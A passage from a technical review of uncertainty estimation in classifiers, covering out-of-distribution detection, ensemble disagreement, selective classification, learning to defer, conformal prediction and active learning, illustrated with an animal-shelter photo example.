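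The argument is weaker than it looks for some shifts, because it assumes that enough familiar data would determine all the parameters. In Young's example with two regions, unlimited data from one region would not reduce uncertainty about the other, and a model that represented this would remain uncertain there. A single layer on top of fixed features has too few parameters to remain uncertain in this way. The argument does seem right for new classes. The ensemble's uncertainty is about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, so resolving it would never identify the animal as a rabbit.

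Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved the detection of most new classes. However, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under covariate shift.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.
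- Modelling how common each input is in the training data does not determine how likely it is to come from somewhere else.

The last point holds even in one dimension. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking values by how rare they are among familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, whereas ranking them from lowest to highest gives 0.92. But choosing the second ranking requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie.

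Detectors can still be useful despite these problems, and Li and colleagues accept that they sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. The criticism matters most for systems that treat the lack of a flag as evidence that an input is safe. Flagging every shifted input would be a poor goal for graceful degradation, since the model may still answer some of them correctly.

### Disagreement that disappears as models grow

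Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among their members, and that disagreement tends to shrink as the members get larger. Andreas Kirsch calls this epistemic collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* and derives it for the case where each member is itself an ensemble.

If the shelter trained hundreds of networks, each equally likely to give photograph C, the new breed, a "cat" probability of 95% or 5%, the variance of their forecasts would be 0.2025. If it then sorted the networks into groups of four and used only each group's average, the variance between groups would be about 0.05. With groups of 100, it would be 0.002, and every group would give C a probability close to 50%. The entropy split would then label nearly all the uncertainty aleatoric, and photograph C would look just like the blurred photograph B, even though the networks within each group still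 disagree.

Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, the measured epistemic uncertainty about pictures of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting those pictures slowly fell.

Kirsch proposes that a single wide network may act like an average over an ensemble because it combines the outputs of many internal units. Separately trained wide networks would then agree for the same reason that large ensembles do. Disagreement provably collapses in ensembles of ensembles, but this explanation is still a hypothesis for wide networks. The shrinkage in wide networks is well documented. In ensembles of small networks trained on handwritten digits, Kirsch found that mutual information fell as the networks became wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same.

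To look for hidden disagreement, Kirsch searched one wide network for ten smaller networks, each a subset of its weights, that did well on the training data and differed from one another as much as possible. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch says that this fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. The search rewarded differences between the subsets, so some disagreement was bound to appear. When he used total uncertainty to detect unfamiliar pictures, the ensemble of smaller networks did worse than the original network.

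For large vision models, Kirsch used a simpler method. These models average information from different parts of an image before choosing a label. He removed the averaging and treated the predictions for the separate parts as an ensemble. Disagreement within the ensemble was often a better guide to which predictions were accurate than the entropy of the original ResNet models' predictions. However, calibration got worse, and the advantage mostly disappeared after temperature scaling.

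Epistemic estimates can shrink and still be useful. In the experiment with handwritten digits, wider networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar pictures even though their epistemic estimates were smaller. The estimates still ranked the pictures well, but a threshold chosen for a narrow network would have missed many of the unfamiliar ones. In other experiments, the ranking also got worse. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection dropped significantly for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

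### What a small ensemble cannot express

A small ensemble cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even if its members are ideal. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows which combinations are impossible under the entropy split.

Suppose four members of a five-member ensemble are certain that a photograph shows a dog, and the fifth gives "cat" a probability of 10%. The average probability of "cat" is 2%, and the total uncertainty is 0.098 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Of this, 0.065 is aleatoric and 0.033 is epistemic. With five members and two classes, 0.033 is the highest epistemic uncertainty possible when the average probability of "cat" is 2%.

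An ensemble's uncertainty is purely epistemic only if every member is certain. With five members, the smallest such disagreement has one member certain of "cat" and four certain of "dog", so the average probability of "cat" is 20%. Any average between 0 and 20% requires at least one member to be unsure, and that member's uncertainty counts as aleatoric. With fifty members, one certain of "cat" and the rest certain of "dog" give an average of 2%, and all 0.098 nats of uncertainty are epistemic.

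The same formulas imply that a five-member ensemble's aleatoric estimate must exceed its epistemic estimate whenever the members' average confidence is above about 93%. This makes confident errors harder to detect from the epistemic estimate, because the only warning may be slightly lower confidence in one member, and most of that uncertainty is counted as aleatoric. The limit does not change total uncertainty, so it does not affect a system that follows Chow's rule. It also does not explain the result for photograph D, where all four networks made the same forecast.

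Christensen and colleagues describe a set of curves on which all but one member of an ensemble are certain. They proved that aleatoric uncertainty on these curves is at most log(2)/*N* for an ensemble of *N* members, or 0.139 nats for five members and 0.014 for fifty. They conjecture that the curves are the exact boundary of what is possible, but have proved this only for two classes. With more classes, their simulations and trained ensembles agree with the conjecture.

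The limit may also contribute to epistemic collapse. Larger networks are usually more confident, so more of their predictions fall in the range where aleatoric uncertainty must be larger than epistemic uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues trained ensembles of networks with between 4 million and 41 million parameters, and epistemic uncertainty fell to about 20% of the total for the largest. They don't regard the limit as the only cause.

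Adding ensemble members raised the epistemic share of uncertainty and improved the detection of unfamiliar classes. Some of the rise is purely statistical, since a small sample of members will on average understate the disagreement in the population they are drawn from. Larger ensembles did not clearly make the aleatoric and epistemic estimates less entangled.

### What training does not teach

Evidential networks are trained to output their own epistemic uncertainty, to avoid the extra computation an ensemble requires. Bengs and colleagues show that the usual training method does not reward correct estimates of this uncertainty. The training data contain labels, such as heads or tails, but no examples of how uncertain a forecaster should be about a coin's bias.

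The problem is easy to see with squared error. Suppose the network outputs a distribution over possible biases with mean *m* and variance *v*, and training minimises the expected error of a bias drawn from it. For an outcome *y* (1 for heads, 0 for tails), this expected error is

(*m* − *y*)² + *v*.

Variance in the predicted distribution over a coin's bias can only add to the loss, so the best variance is zero. The optimal output is therefore a bias of exactly 70% with no epistemic uncertainty, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or 7,000 heads in 10,000. Bengs and colleagues proved this for a wide class of losses that includes cross-entropy.

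Designers of evidential networks therefore add a penalty for moving away from complete ignorance, but the reported uncertainty then depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In simulations with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues scored this uncertainty from 0 (complete certainty) to about 10 (complete ignorance). After ten tosses, the score was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1 and almost 10 with a weight of 10. The score was 6.5 both after 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 and after 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10, so a reader could not tell from the score alone how much data it was based on.

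Bengs and colleagues proved that too small a weight on the penalty removes all uncertainty and that too large a weight stops the distribution from settling on the true bias. They did not prove that every weight in between fails. But even a weight that worked on familiar inputs would not determine the output for a hairless cat, because the whole loss, including the penalty, is computed only on the training examples.

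Ensembles avoid this problem but have others. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that the usual methods leave out an important part of epistemic uncertainty, the errors that all of an ensemble's members share, as on photograph D. Networks that also learn a variance count these errors as noise.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial curve whose left side oscillated rapidly with almost no noise, while its right side was smooth and noisy. An ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, so more data or a better model would have helped most on the left. Yet its epistemic estimate there was low and its aleatoric estimate was far too high. A system that used these estimates to choose which examples to label would have neglected the left side. That side contained training data, so this failure can occur without a distribution shift.

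The members of an ensemble usually train on the same data, so the ensemble also misses some of the uncertainty that comes from having only one training set. To measure this missing uncertainty, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets from the artificial curve and trained networks from 10 random starts on each. The predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of ten. Training each member of an ensemble on a random resample of the same data did not fully close the gap.

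They recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that could be reduced. This is a sensible default, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold. Some Bayesian methods in their experiments gave higher estimates when data were scarce, but mainly because those methods had failed to learn the curve.

### How to recognise each cause

These problems can produce similar errors, but developers can often tell them apart by changing one thing at a time:

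| Cause | What to try | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence grows with distance | Multiply the inputs by increasing factors, within the range the system could receive | Confidence rises as the inputs become more extreme |
| The network lacks the right features | Train a simple classifier on its internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar examples | The classifier cannot separate them, although people easily can |
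| Disagreement shrinks with model size | Train narrow and wide versions on the same data | The wide version has lower epistemic estimates on all inputs, at similar accuracy |
| The ensemble is too small | Add members of the same design | The epistemic share of confident predictions rises |
| The training loss does not determine epistemic uncertainty | Retrain with a different penalty weight | The epistemic estimate changes greatly while accuracy stays about the same |
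| The model's bias counts as noise | Collect repeated labels where the aleatoric estimate is high | The labels agree with one another, but the networks all make the same error |

If the simple classifier separates the familiar and unfamiliar examples but the detector doesn't, the features that distinguish them are present and the detector is using others. Either way, the check covers only unfamiliar classes for which somebody has collected examples, so the shelter can't run it for rabbits until it has photographs of rabbits.

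A low epistemic share can come from a small ensemble or from a collapse in large models. If the share levels off at a low value as the shelter adds members to the ensemble, the ensemble's size is not the main cause. The shelter can then compare how well the narrow and wide versions rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. If the wide version ranks them just as well, a new threshold may be enough, but if it ranks them worse, no threshold will recover the information hidden by averaging.

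## Passive responses: abstaining, handing over and answering less precisely

A fixed model can respond to an uncertain input by abstaining, handing it to someone else or giving a less precise answer. Most such systems compare a score with a threshold, which developers usually have to choose using only familiar data. Whether the system degrades gracefully depends on how well that threshold works once the inputs change.

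### Setting a threshold

In selective classification, the model labels every input, a second function gives each label a confidence score, and the system abstains by withholding any label that scores below a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the result in terms of coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers.

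To choose a threshold, a developer runs the model on labelled inputs that played no part in training and tries several values. Here are invented results for 1,000 photographs:

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 100% | 9% |
| 70% | 900 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| 85% | 800 | 24 | 80% | 3% |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the last two columns, with coverage on the horizontal axis. A shelter that tolerates 3% errors finds the highest coverage at which the curve is no higher than 3%, which here is 80%. If the curve stayed at 9% at every coverage, the score would be useless, because the withheld labels would be right as often as the others.

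*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best possible one. This model labels 910 photographs correctly, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 910 without error. At 80% coverage it therefore falls 3 points short of perfect. Part of that shortfall may be unavoidable, because no score can predict whether a guess about a badly blurred photograph will be right.

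The estimate of 3% is uncertain, since 24 errors in 800 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 4%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm allows for this. It picks the threshold with the highest coverage for which the true risk has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding the target. Jaeger and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 with a target of 15%. The risk stayed close to the target on familiar test pictures but exceeded it when they corrupted the pictures.

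Jaeger and colleagues stress that choosing a threshold doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The score could be a distance or any other number, because the developer looks up the error rate at each value. But the developer measures those error rates on familiar data, and after a shift the same score can correspond to a very different error rate.

### The same threshold after a shift

Suppose two models have the results above on familiar photographs, and the shelter sets both to answer only when their confidence is at least 85%. The photographs then change, and each model would label only 600 of 1,000 correctly if it had to label them all. The first model is overconfident on the new photographs, while the second stays well calibrated.

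| | Answered | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, familiar data | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| Overconfident model, shifted data | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| Well-calibrated model, shifted data | 300 | 9 | 3% |

The second model degrades gracefully because its error rate stays the same while its coverage falls from 80% to 30%. The first model answers nearly as many photographs as before and gets one in five wrong.

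Both models may rank the photographs in the same order and so have the same risk–coverage curve on the shifted data, with 3% risk at 30% coverage and 20% risk at 70% coverage. The overconfident model fails because its threshold now corresponds to the wrong point on that curve. A developer with labels for the new photographs could move the threshold, but one without them cannot tell where to put it. A better ranking would not be enough either. Only 600 of the predicted labels are correct, so any system that uses them to answer 700 photographs makes at least 100 errors, or 14%.

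Graceful degradation can still be expensive. The shelter's prices are 10 for an error and 2 for a handover to a faultless expert. At these prices, 1,000 familiar photographs cost 640, while the shifted ones cost 2,000 with the overconfident model and 1,490 with the calibrated one. The calibrated model's cost more than doubles, even though its error rate has not changed.

Recalibrating the first model on familiar data would not turn it into the second. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a correction does not change which inputs the system accepts at a given coverage if it keeps the confidences in the same order. If the developer applies such a correction and moves the threshold to match, the system answers the same photographs as before, including the shifted ones.

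Temperature scaling can change the order in which inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. For example, a model that distinguishes 101 breeds might give one photograph 60% for its first choice and 40% for a single rival, and another photograph 62% for its first choice with the rest spread evenly over the other 100 breeds. At *T* = 2, the first choices drop to 55% and 11%, so the photographs swap places. But in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling barely changed the risk–coverage curve. An ensemble of five networks came closest to the best possible curve, because averaging their predictions reordered the inputs.

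They also suggest a way to find out whether a ranking can be improved. A developer trains a second model to predict the first model's errors from that model's internal representations. If this predictor finds the errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the confidence score leaves out information that the representations contain.

Rabanser and Papernot found that the curves moved further from the best possible ones under shift, when they tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and on tissue slides from a hospital system absent from the training data. Their best possible curve already allows for the model's lower accuracy on shifted data, so the wider gap means the confidence score had also become worse at picking out the inputs the model could still classify correctly.

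No method can guarantee accurate answers on every input under an arbitrary shift. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises theory showing that a guarantee must either assume something about the structure of the problem or allow the system to leave some inputs unanswered. PQ learning, a framework that takes the second route, limits the errors among the answers on new data and the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects. It doesn't guarantee any particular coverage on the new data, so a system could satisfy it by rejecting all of that data. Another framework allows the system to reject a whole batch of new data, which for the shelter would mean switching off the classifier for the winter.

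### Plain confidence is hard to beat

The simplest confidence score, often called softmax confidence, is the probability a network gives to its most likely class. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with scores from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against one another. They tested the scores on corrupted images, images from new hospitals and camera sites, unseen varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. Their main measure was the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among the answers the network gives, averaged over all confidence thresholds.

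None of the more elaborate methods beat softmax confidence across all the test sets and shifts. Softmax confidence, whether taken from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on every familiar test set and under every shift except new classes. Three methods that train networks specifically to detect their own errors did poorly on more complex datasets and under covariate shift.

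Softmax confidence is hard to beat, but it can still rank inputs poorly. In one test, which resembles the shelter's problem with new breeds, a network learned 13 broad categories and then received varieties of them that were missing from its training data. Its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 63.6%, and the area rose from 0.008 to 0.175. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would give an area of about 0.076. More than half of the average error rate therefore came from ranking some wrong answers above correct ones, though some of this may be due to ambiguous pictures that no score could rank.

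Scores designed for out-of-distribution detection did best on new classes that look very different from the familiar ones. This advantage mostly disappeared on new classes that resemble the familiar ones. On wildlife camera images that included species held out of training, the Mahalanobis score had an area of 0.360, compared with 0.267 for softmax confidence from the same type of network.

Rounding error has made softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers normally store these probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident network produces many that round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, storing them with 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting one large network's errors from 0.86 to 0.95. This is worth checking before comparing a new score with plain confidence, since the change takes almost no extra work.

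Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, explain when plain confidence is the best possible score. They apply a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The ideal score for an input is

(how common it is among inputs the model gets right) / (how common it is among inputs the model gets wrong),

or anything that puts inputs in the same order, such as the probability that the label is right. Softmax confidence is therefore optimal if it equals that probability for every single input. Calibration on average is not enough, as the dim photographs at the shelter showed.

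They also propose scores that estimate the ratio directly. One divides an input's distance to the nearest training examples that the model labelled wrongly by its distance to the nearest ones it labelled correctly, then takes the log. A photograph 4 units from the first group and 2 from the second scores log(4/2), or 0.69. With the distances swapped, it scores −0.69. Adding such a score to one based on the network's raw outputs combines the two kinds of evidence.

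Heng and Soh report that their methods consistently outperform existing scores under covariate shift on image and language tasks. This doesn't contradict the earlier benchmark, which tested none of these combinations. But both groups of examples come from the training data, so the method provides little information about inputs unlike that data. A photograph 20 units from one group and 22 from the other scores 0.1, which is close to neutral, and whether the system abstains then depends mostly on the threshold and the network's confidence.

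### Combining the two uncertainties

Many systems score epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, one after the other. If an input looks too unfamiliar, the system rejects it. Otherwise, it classifies the input and reports the class probabilities. Developers often set the rejection threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) finds three faults in this rule. It ignores how clear the answer is, so it may reject an unusual photograph that clearly shows a cat. It also accepts or rejects with total certainty, so it gives no calibrated probability that an input is unfamiliar. The unfamiliarity score may also have the wrong scale, for example by growing too slowly as inputs become stranger.

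Their alternative, U2C, treats "unfamiliar" as one more class:

1. Take familiar images that played no part in training, and relabel the 5% with the highest unfamiliarity scores as "unfamiliar".
2. Fit a curve that converts the unfamiliarity score into a raw score for the extra class, so that the resulting probabilities match the new labels as well as possible.
3. For a new image, turn the raw scores of all the classes into probabilities and choose the largest. If it belongs to the extra class, reject the image.

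Suppose two photographs both have a raw score of 2 for "unfamiliar". The first scores 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", which gives probabilities of 84% cat, 4% dog and 11% unfamiliar, so the system answers "cat". The second scores 1 for both "cat" and "dog", which gives 21% cat, 21% dog and 58% unfamiliar, so the system rejects it. The usual rule would treat both photographs alike because their raw scores for "unfamiliar" are equal.

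This flexibility can lead U2C to give wrong answers with high confidence. If a photograph of a hairless cat scores 6 for "unfamiliar", 9 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", U2C answers "dog" with 95% confidence, whereas the usual rule would reject the photograph if its unfamiliarity exceeded the threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this combination of little evidence and high confidence the "Dunning-Kruger" region. In their analysis, the usual rule does better than U2C on new classes when more of the unfamiliar inputs fall in this region than in the opposite one, where the answer is unclear but the input looks only mildly unusual.

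They tested both rules on an ImageNet network with four unfamiliarity scores. Most of the gains were on new classes, where the only correct response is to reject. On wildlife photographs, with a score based on distance to the nearest familiar images, U2C cut the share of inputs the system labelled wrongly from 58.5% to 51.1%. On corrupted images and artistic renditions of familiar objects, errors changed little and mostly rose, by up to 1 percentage point.

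The choice of unfamiliarity score mattered much more than the choice of rule. On new classes that resemble familiar ones, the usual rule wrongly labelled 31% of images with the Mahalanobis score and 68% to 77% with the other three. Switching to U2C changed these figures by at most 5 percentage points. However, the Mahalanobis score had a higher error rate on familiar test images, at 34% compared with 25% to 27% for the others.

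The results for corrupted images are hard to interpret because the error rate counts rejecting an image from a familiar class as an error. An error rate of 68% could come from a system that mislabels most corrupted images or from one that sensibly rejects them. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz show that U2C helps with new classes, but we would need to count rejections and wrong labels separately to tell whether it degrades more gracefully under covariate shift.

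### Handing over to an expert who makes mistakes

A system that abstains often hands the case to an expert, and then the decision should also depend on whether the expert will do better. Learning to defer trains the classifier and the handover rule together, using examples that include both the correct label and the expert's answer. In Mozannar and Sontag's method, the network has one output for each class and an extra one for handing over. For every example, training raises the output for the correct label, and it also raises the handover output if the expert was right.

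With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy. For photograph C, the unfamiliar breed, "cat" and "dog" each have a probability of 50% and the staff member is right 95% of the time. The outputs become 0.26, 0.26 and 0.49, so the network hands the photograph over. For the blurred photograph B, the staff member is right only half the time, so all three outputs are one third and handing it over gains nothing.

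Dividing the handover output by the sum of the others recovers the expert's accuracy, which is 95% for C. But the network doesn't limit this ratio to 100%, and a handover output of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) identified this problem in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* and instead trained a separate yes-or-no output for each option.

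A distribution shift can change both the model's accuracy and the expert's, but the handover rule has learned only how they compare on familiar data. In bright light, the network might be right about tabbies 95% of the time and the staff 97%, so handing over gains too little to be worthwhile. If these figures fall to 60% and 90% in winter, handing over becomes worthwhile, but the network may keep answering as it did in bright light. If the expert is a larger network trained on the same pictures, its accuracy may fall just as far, and extra handovers would then be wasted.

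Staff errors can even make the calibrated model more expensive than the overconfident one. Under shift, the calibrated model hands over 700 photographs and the overconfident one 300. If the staff mislabel the same share of photographs in both cases, the calibrated model is cheaper only while that share is below about 13%. Above that, the staff's working time and mistakes on the 400 additional photographs cost more than the model's mistakes on them would have.

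Handovers also rise from 200 to 700 just as the photographs become harder. A small team may have to hurry, and that alone may push its error rate past 13%. Before relying on handovers, the shelter should estimate how many its staff could handle in a bad week and decide what happens to the rest.

### Answering at a coarser level

For some questions, a system that is unsure of the precise label can give a useful, less precise answer instead of abstaining. If it cannot tell whether a picture shows a van or a truck, it can answer "vehicle". Similarly, Dymond's drone can report a flood without naming the land beneath it.

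In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012) developed a method for choosing how specific an answer should be. They arrange the classes in a tree and reward each correct answer according to how many possibilities it rules out. With eight classes, four of them vehicles and four animals, "van" narrows eight options to one and scores 3 bits. "Vehicle" halves the options and scores 1 bit, and "something" scores zero. The probability that a coarse answer is correct is the sum of the probabilities of the classes below it in the tree.

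Maximising the expected reward alone would favour risky, precise answers. The method therefore adds a bonus λ to the reward for every correct answer and chooses the answer with the highest value of

probability × (reward + λ).

Suppose a picture gets 60% for "van", 35% for "truck", 3% for other vehicles and 2% for animals, so that "vehicle" has 98%:

| Bonus λ | "Van" | "Vehicle" | "Something" |
|---|---|---|---|
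| 0 | **1.8** | 0.98 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | **5.88** | 5 |
| 100 | 61.8 | 98.98 | **100** |

A larger bonus makes the answers vaguer and more often right. The developer uses labelled data to search for the smallest bonus, λ, that reaches the target accuracy, say 95%. Deng and colleagues proved that under practical conditions this search finds the most informative answers that meet the target, and they tested it on datasets with 65 to more than 10,000 classes. A system that always answers "something" is never wrong, so accuracy has to be read together with how specific the answers are, just as risk is read together with coverage.

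Coarser answers are more useful than abstention when new classes belong to a familiar group. If an ambulance appears and the network divides its probability between "van" and "truck", it can correctly answer "vehicle" even though all its precise labels are wrong. The method can't help when the network is 99% sure of "van". It also isn't guaranteed to meet its accuracy target on shifted data, because the developer chose λ on familiar data.

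The classifier that works best on familiar classes may not work best on new ones. *Hierarchical Classification at Multiple Operating Points* (Valmadre, 2022) compared ordinary networks, which score a broad category by adding up the probabilities of the classes within it, with top-down classifiers, which start at the broadest category and work down the class hierarchy. On familiar classes, the ordinary networks gave the better trade-off between correctness and specificity at every level of specificity, but the top-down classifiers did relatively well on unseen classes.

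Whether a coarser answer is worth giving depends on the decision. The label "flooded" may be enough to decide where to send a rescue boat, but "mammal" doesn't help a shelter decide whether to put an animal in the cat room or the dog kennels.

### Prediction sets

A system can also give several labels at once, and conformal prediction chooses them so that the set contains the correct one at a stated rate. The standard version with a target of 90% works like this:

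1. Set aside 99 labelled reference photographs that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by subtracting from 1 the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, keep every label whose own score would be 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

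If the system assigns a photograph a 95% probability of being a cat, the set is {cat}. If it assigns 50% to cat, 30% to dog and 20% to rabbit, the set contains all three labels. Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the correct label, not the share of inputs that the system answers.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 others, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest reference score. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a bad network produces larger sets.

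The argument requires the 100 photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A shift breaks this condition. The 90% is also an average. Suppose 80% of the reference photographs are bright, and the sets contain the correct label for 95% of the bright photographs but only 70% of the dim ones. The overall rate is then 90%, but it drops to 70% in winter, when every photograph is dim. If the network has no rabbit class, the rate for rabbits is zero, because no set can include the missing label.

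*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to covariate shift by weighting each reference photograph by how common its type is in the new data relative to the reference set. Dim photographs make up 20% of the reference set and 100% of the winter photographs, so each gets a weight of 5, while bright ones get 0. The cutoff then comes from the dim photographs alone, and the sets grow enough to bring coverage back to 90%.

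The new photograph also gets a weight, which lets the method abstain when few reference photographs resemble it. If one reference photograph in 1,000 shows snow but a third of the winter ones do, a new snowy photograph carries about 25% of the total weight. Because this exceeds the permitted 10% miss rate, the method returns every label, which amounts to abstaining. But users have to know the weights or estimate them, typically by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If that classifier fails to detect the snow, the label sets will be too small. Weighting also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, so it doesn't cover new classes.

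Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped these assumptions and corrected the method from its mistakes. After each prediction, the system learns whether the set contained the correct answer and changes its permitted miss rate:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, every miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Every success raises it by 0.1 points. Nine successes therefore balance one miss, and the long-run miss rate has to approach 10% however the data change.

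This guarantee can be weak until the system has made many predictions. If the permitted rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate is certain to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The guarantee also applies only to the average, not to any particular photograph, so the system could miss every rabbit and make up for it with very large sets for cats.

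Online adjustment needs the correct outcome after each prediction, so it isn't purely passive. The network stays fixed, but new labels keep changing the rule that turns its probabilities into sets. The method suits problems where outcomes become known without extra work, such as forecasting stock market volatility, one of Gibbs and Candès's tests. At the shelter, somebody would have to check every animal, which would already give the staff the label that the classifier was supposed to provide.

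### How much separation these responses need

If the two uncertainties were separate in practice, abstaining on an epistemic score should work best when new classes appear, and abstaining on an aleatoric score should work best on familiar data. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with dropout, using mutual information as the epistemic score. The aleatoric score was generally better on familiar data, but mutual information had no corresponding advantage under shift. On wildlife pictures with unseen species, where mutual information should have helped most, its area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.218 (lower is better), compared with 0.175 for the aleatoric score and 0.180 for plain confidence averaged over the same dropout passes.

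Hofman and colleagues argue that neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic estimate should be judged by how well it ranks inputs for abstention, because that ranking should be based on total uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the estimates, but it also weakens the case for separating them.

The total uncertainty estimate still has to reflect what the model failed to learn. The overconfident model answered 700 shifted photographs because its confidence didn't fall when they became unfamiliar. An epistemic estimate can supply the missing information, as the extra class in U2C does for some new classes, even if it isn't cleanly separate from the aleatoric estimate.

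Coarser answers and prediction sets use the class probabilities directly, and learning to defer uses examples of the expert's performance instead of separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Separate estimates can still help if the shelter has no such examples and wants to retake blurred photographs but send unfamiliar breeds to a vet. Even then, measuring each photograph's sharpness directly might work better than relying on the networks' aleatoric estimate.

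## Active responses that ask for labels

When the shelter sends a vet a photograph of an unfamiliar breed, the answer settles only that case, and the networks will be just as unsure about the next animal of the breed unless somebody retrains them. Active learning methods choose which inputs to label so that a model improves as much as possible for a given number of labels. Active learning has more reason than abstention to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because a label is worth getting only if the model can learn from it. In experiments, though, methods built on this idea have often done no better than simpler ones, and sometimes no better than random choice.

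### The labelling loop

Active learning repeats the same five steps:

1. Score each unlabelled input by how useful its label seems likely to be.
2. Choose one input or a batch, usually those with the highest scores.
3. Obtain the correct labels from a person or a measurement.
4. Retrain the model with the new labels included.
5. Test it again on labelled data that it did not train on.

In most experiments the inputs come from a stored pool, so the system can compare all of them before it chooses. Deployment is usually closer to a stream, where photographs arrive one at a time and the system has to decide on each before seeing the later ones. It therefore needs a threshold on the score as well as a ranking, and a shift can change how many photographs exceed that threshold. Suppose the shelter can label 100 of every 1,000 photographs and sets a threshold that 10% of its autumn photographs exceeded.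 If 40% exceed it in winter, the shelter will use all 100 labels on about the first 250 photographs and have none left for a breed that first appears after that.

Storing the photographs and choosing which ones to label at the end of each week avoids part of this problem, as long as the staff can still check the animals. A system that hands uncertain cases to people also collects some labels as a by-product. But Dymond notes that constant requests for labels would defeat the purpose of automating the task.

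### Why total uncertainty wastes labels

Suppose the pool holds 500 blurred photographs like B and 500 photographs of the new breed like C, each with a total entropy of 1 bit. A system that labels the inputs with the highest total entropy, and breaks ties at random, will use about 50 of its first 100 labels on blurred photographs, and the networks learn nothing from those labels.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that avoids this, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). They started from the goal of learning the model's parameters, θ, as quickly as possible. The best input to label is then the one whose label *y* is expected to reduce the entropy of θ the most:

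H(θ) − E[H(θ given *y*)].

This is hard to calculate directly. A network may have millions of parameters, and one would have to update the model for every possible label of every candidate. But the expression equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is the same in both directions, so it can be rewritten as

H(*y*) − E[H(*y* given θ)].

All the entropies are now over the label, which has only a few possible values, and the model needs no trial updates. The result is the epistemic term of the entropy split.

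Photograph C shows that the two forms agree. Before anyone labels it, the two pairs of networks are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the label is "cat", the pair that favoured "cat" becomes 95% likely to be right, and 0.286 bits remain. The same holds for "dog" with the pairs reversed, so the expected reduction is 0.714 bits, which equals C's epistemic term in the entropy split. B's score is zero, so BALD uses all 100 labels on the new breed.

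Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods, including random choice. As expected, choosing by total entropy did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between the classes. It did as well as BALD on many of the real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. The advantage of separating the two uncertainties therefore depends on how many ambiguous inputs the pool contains.

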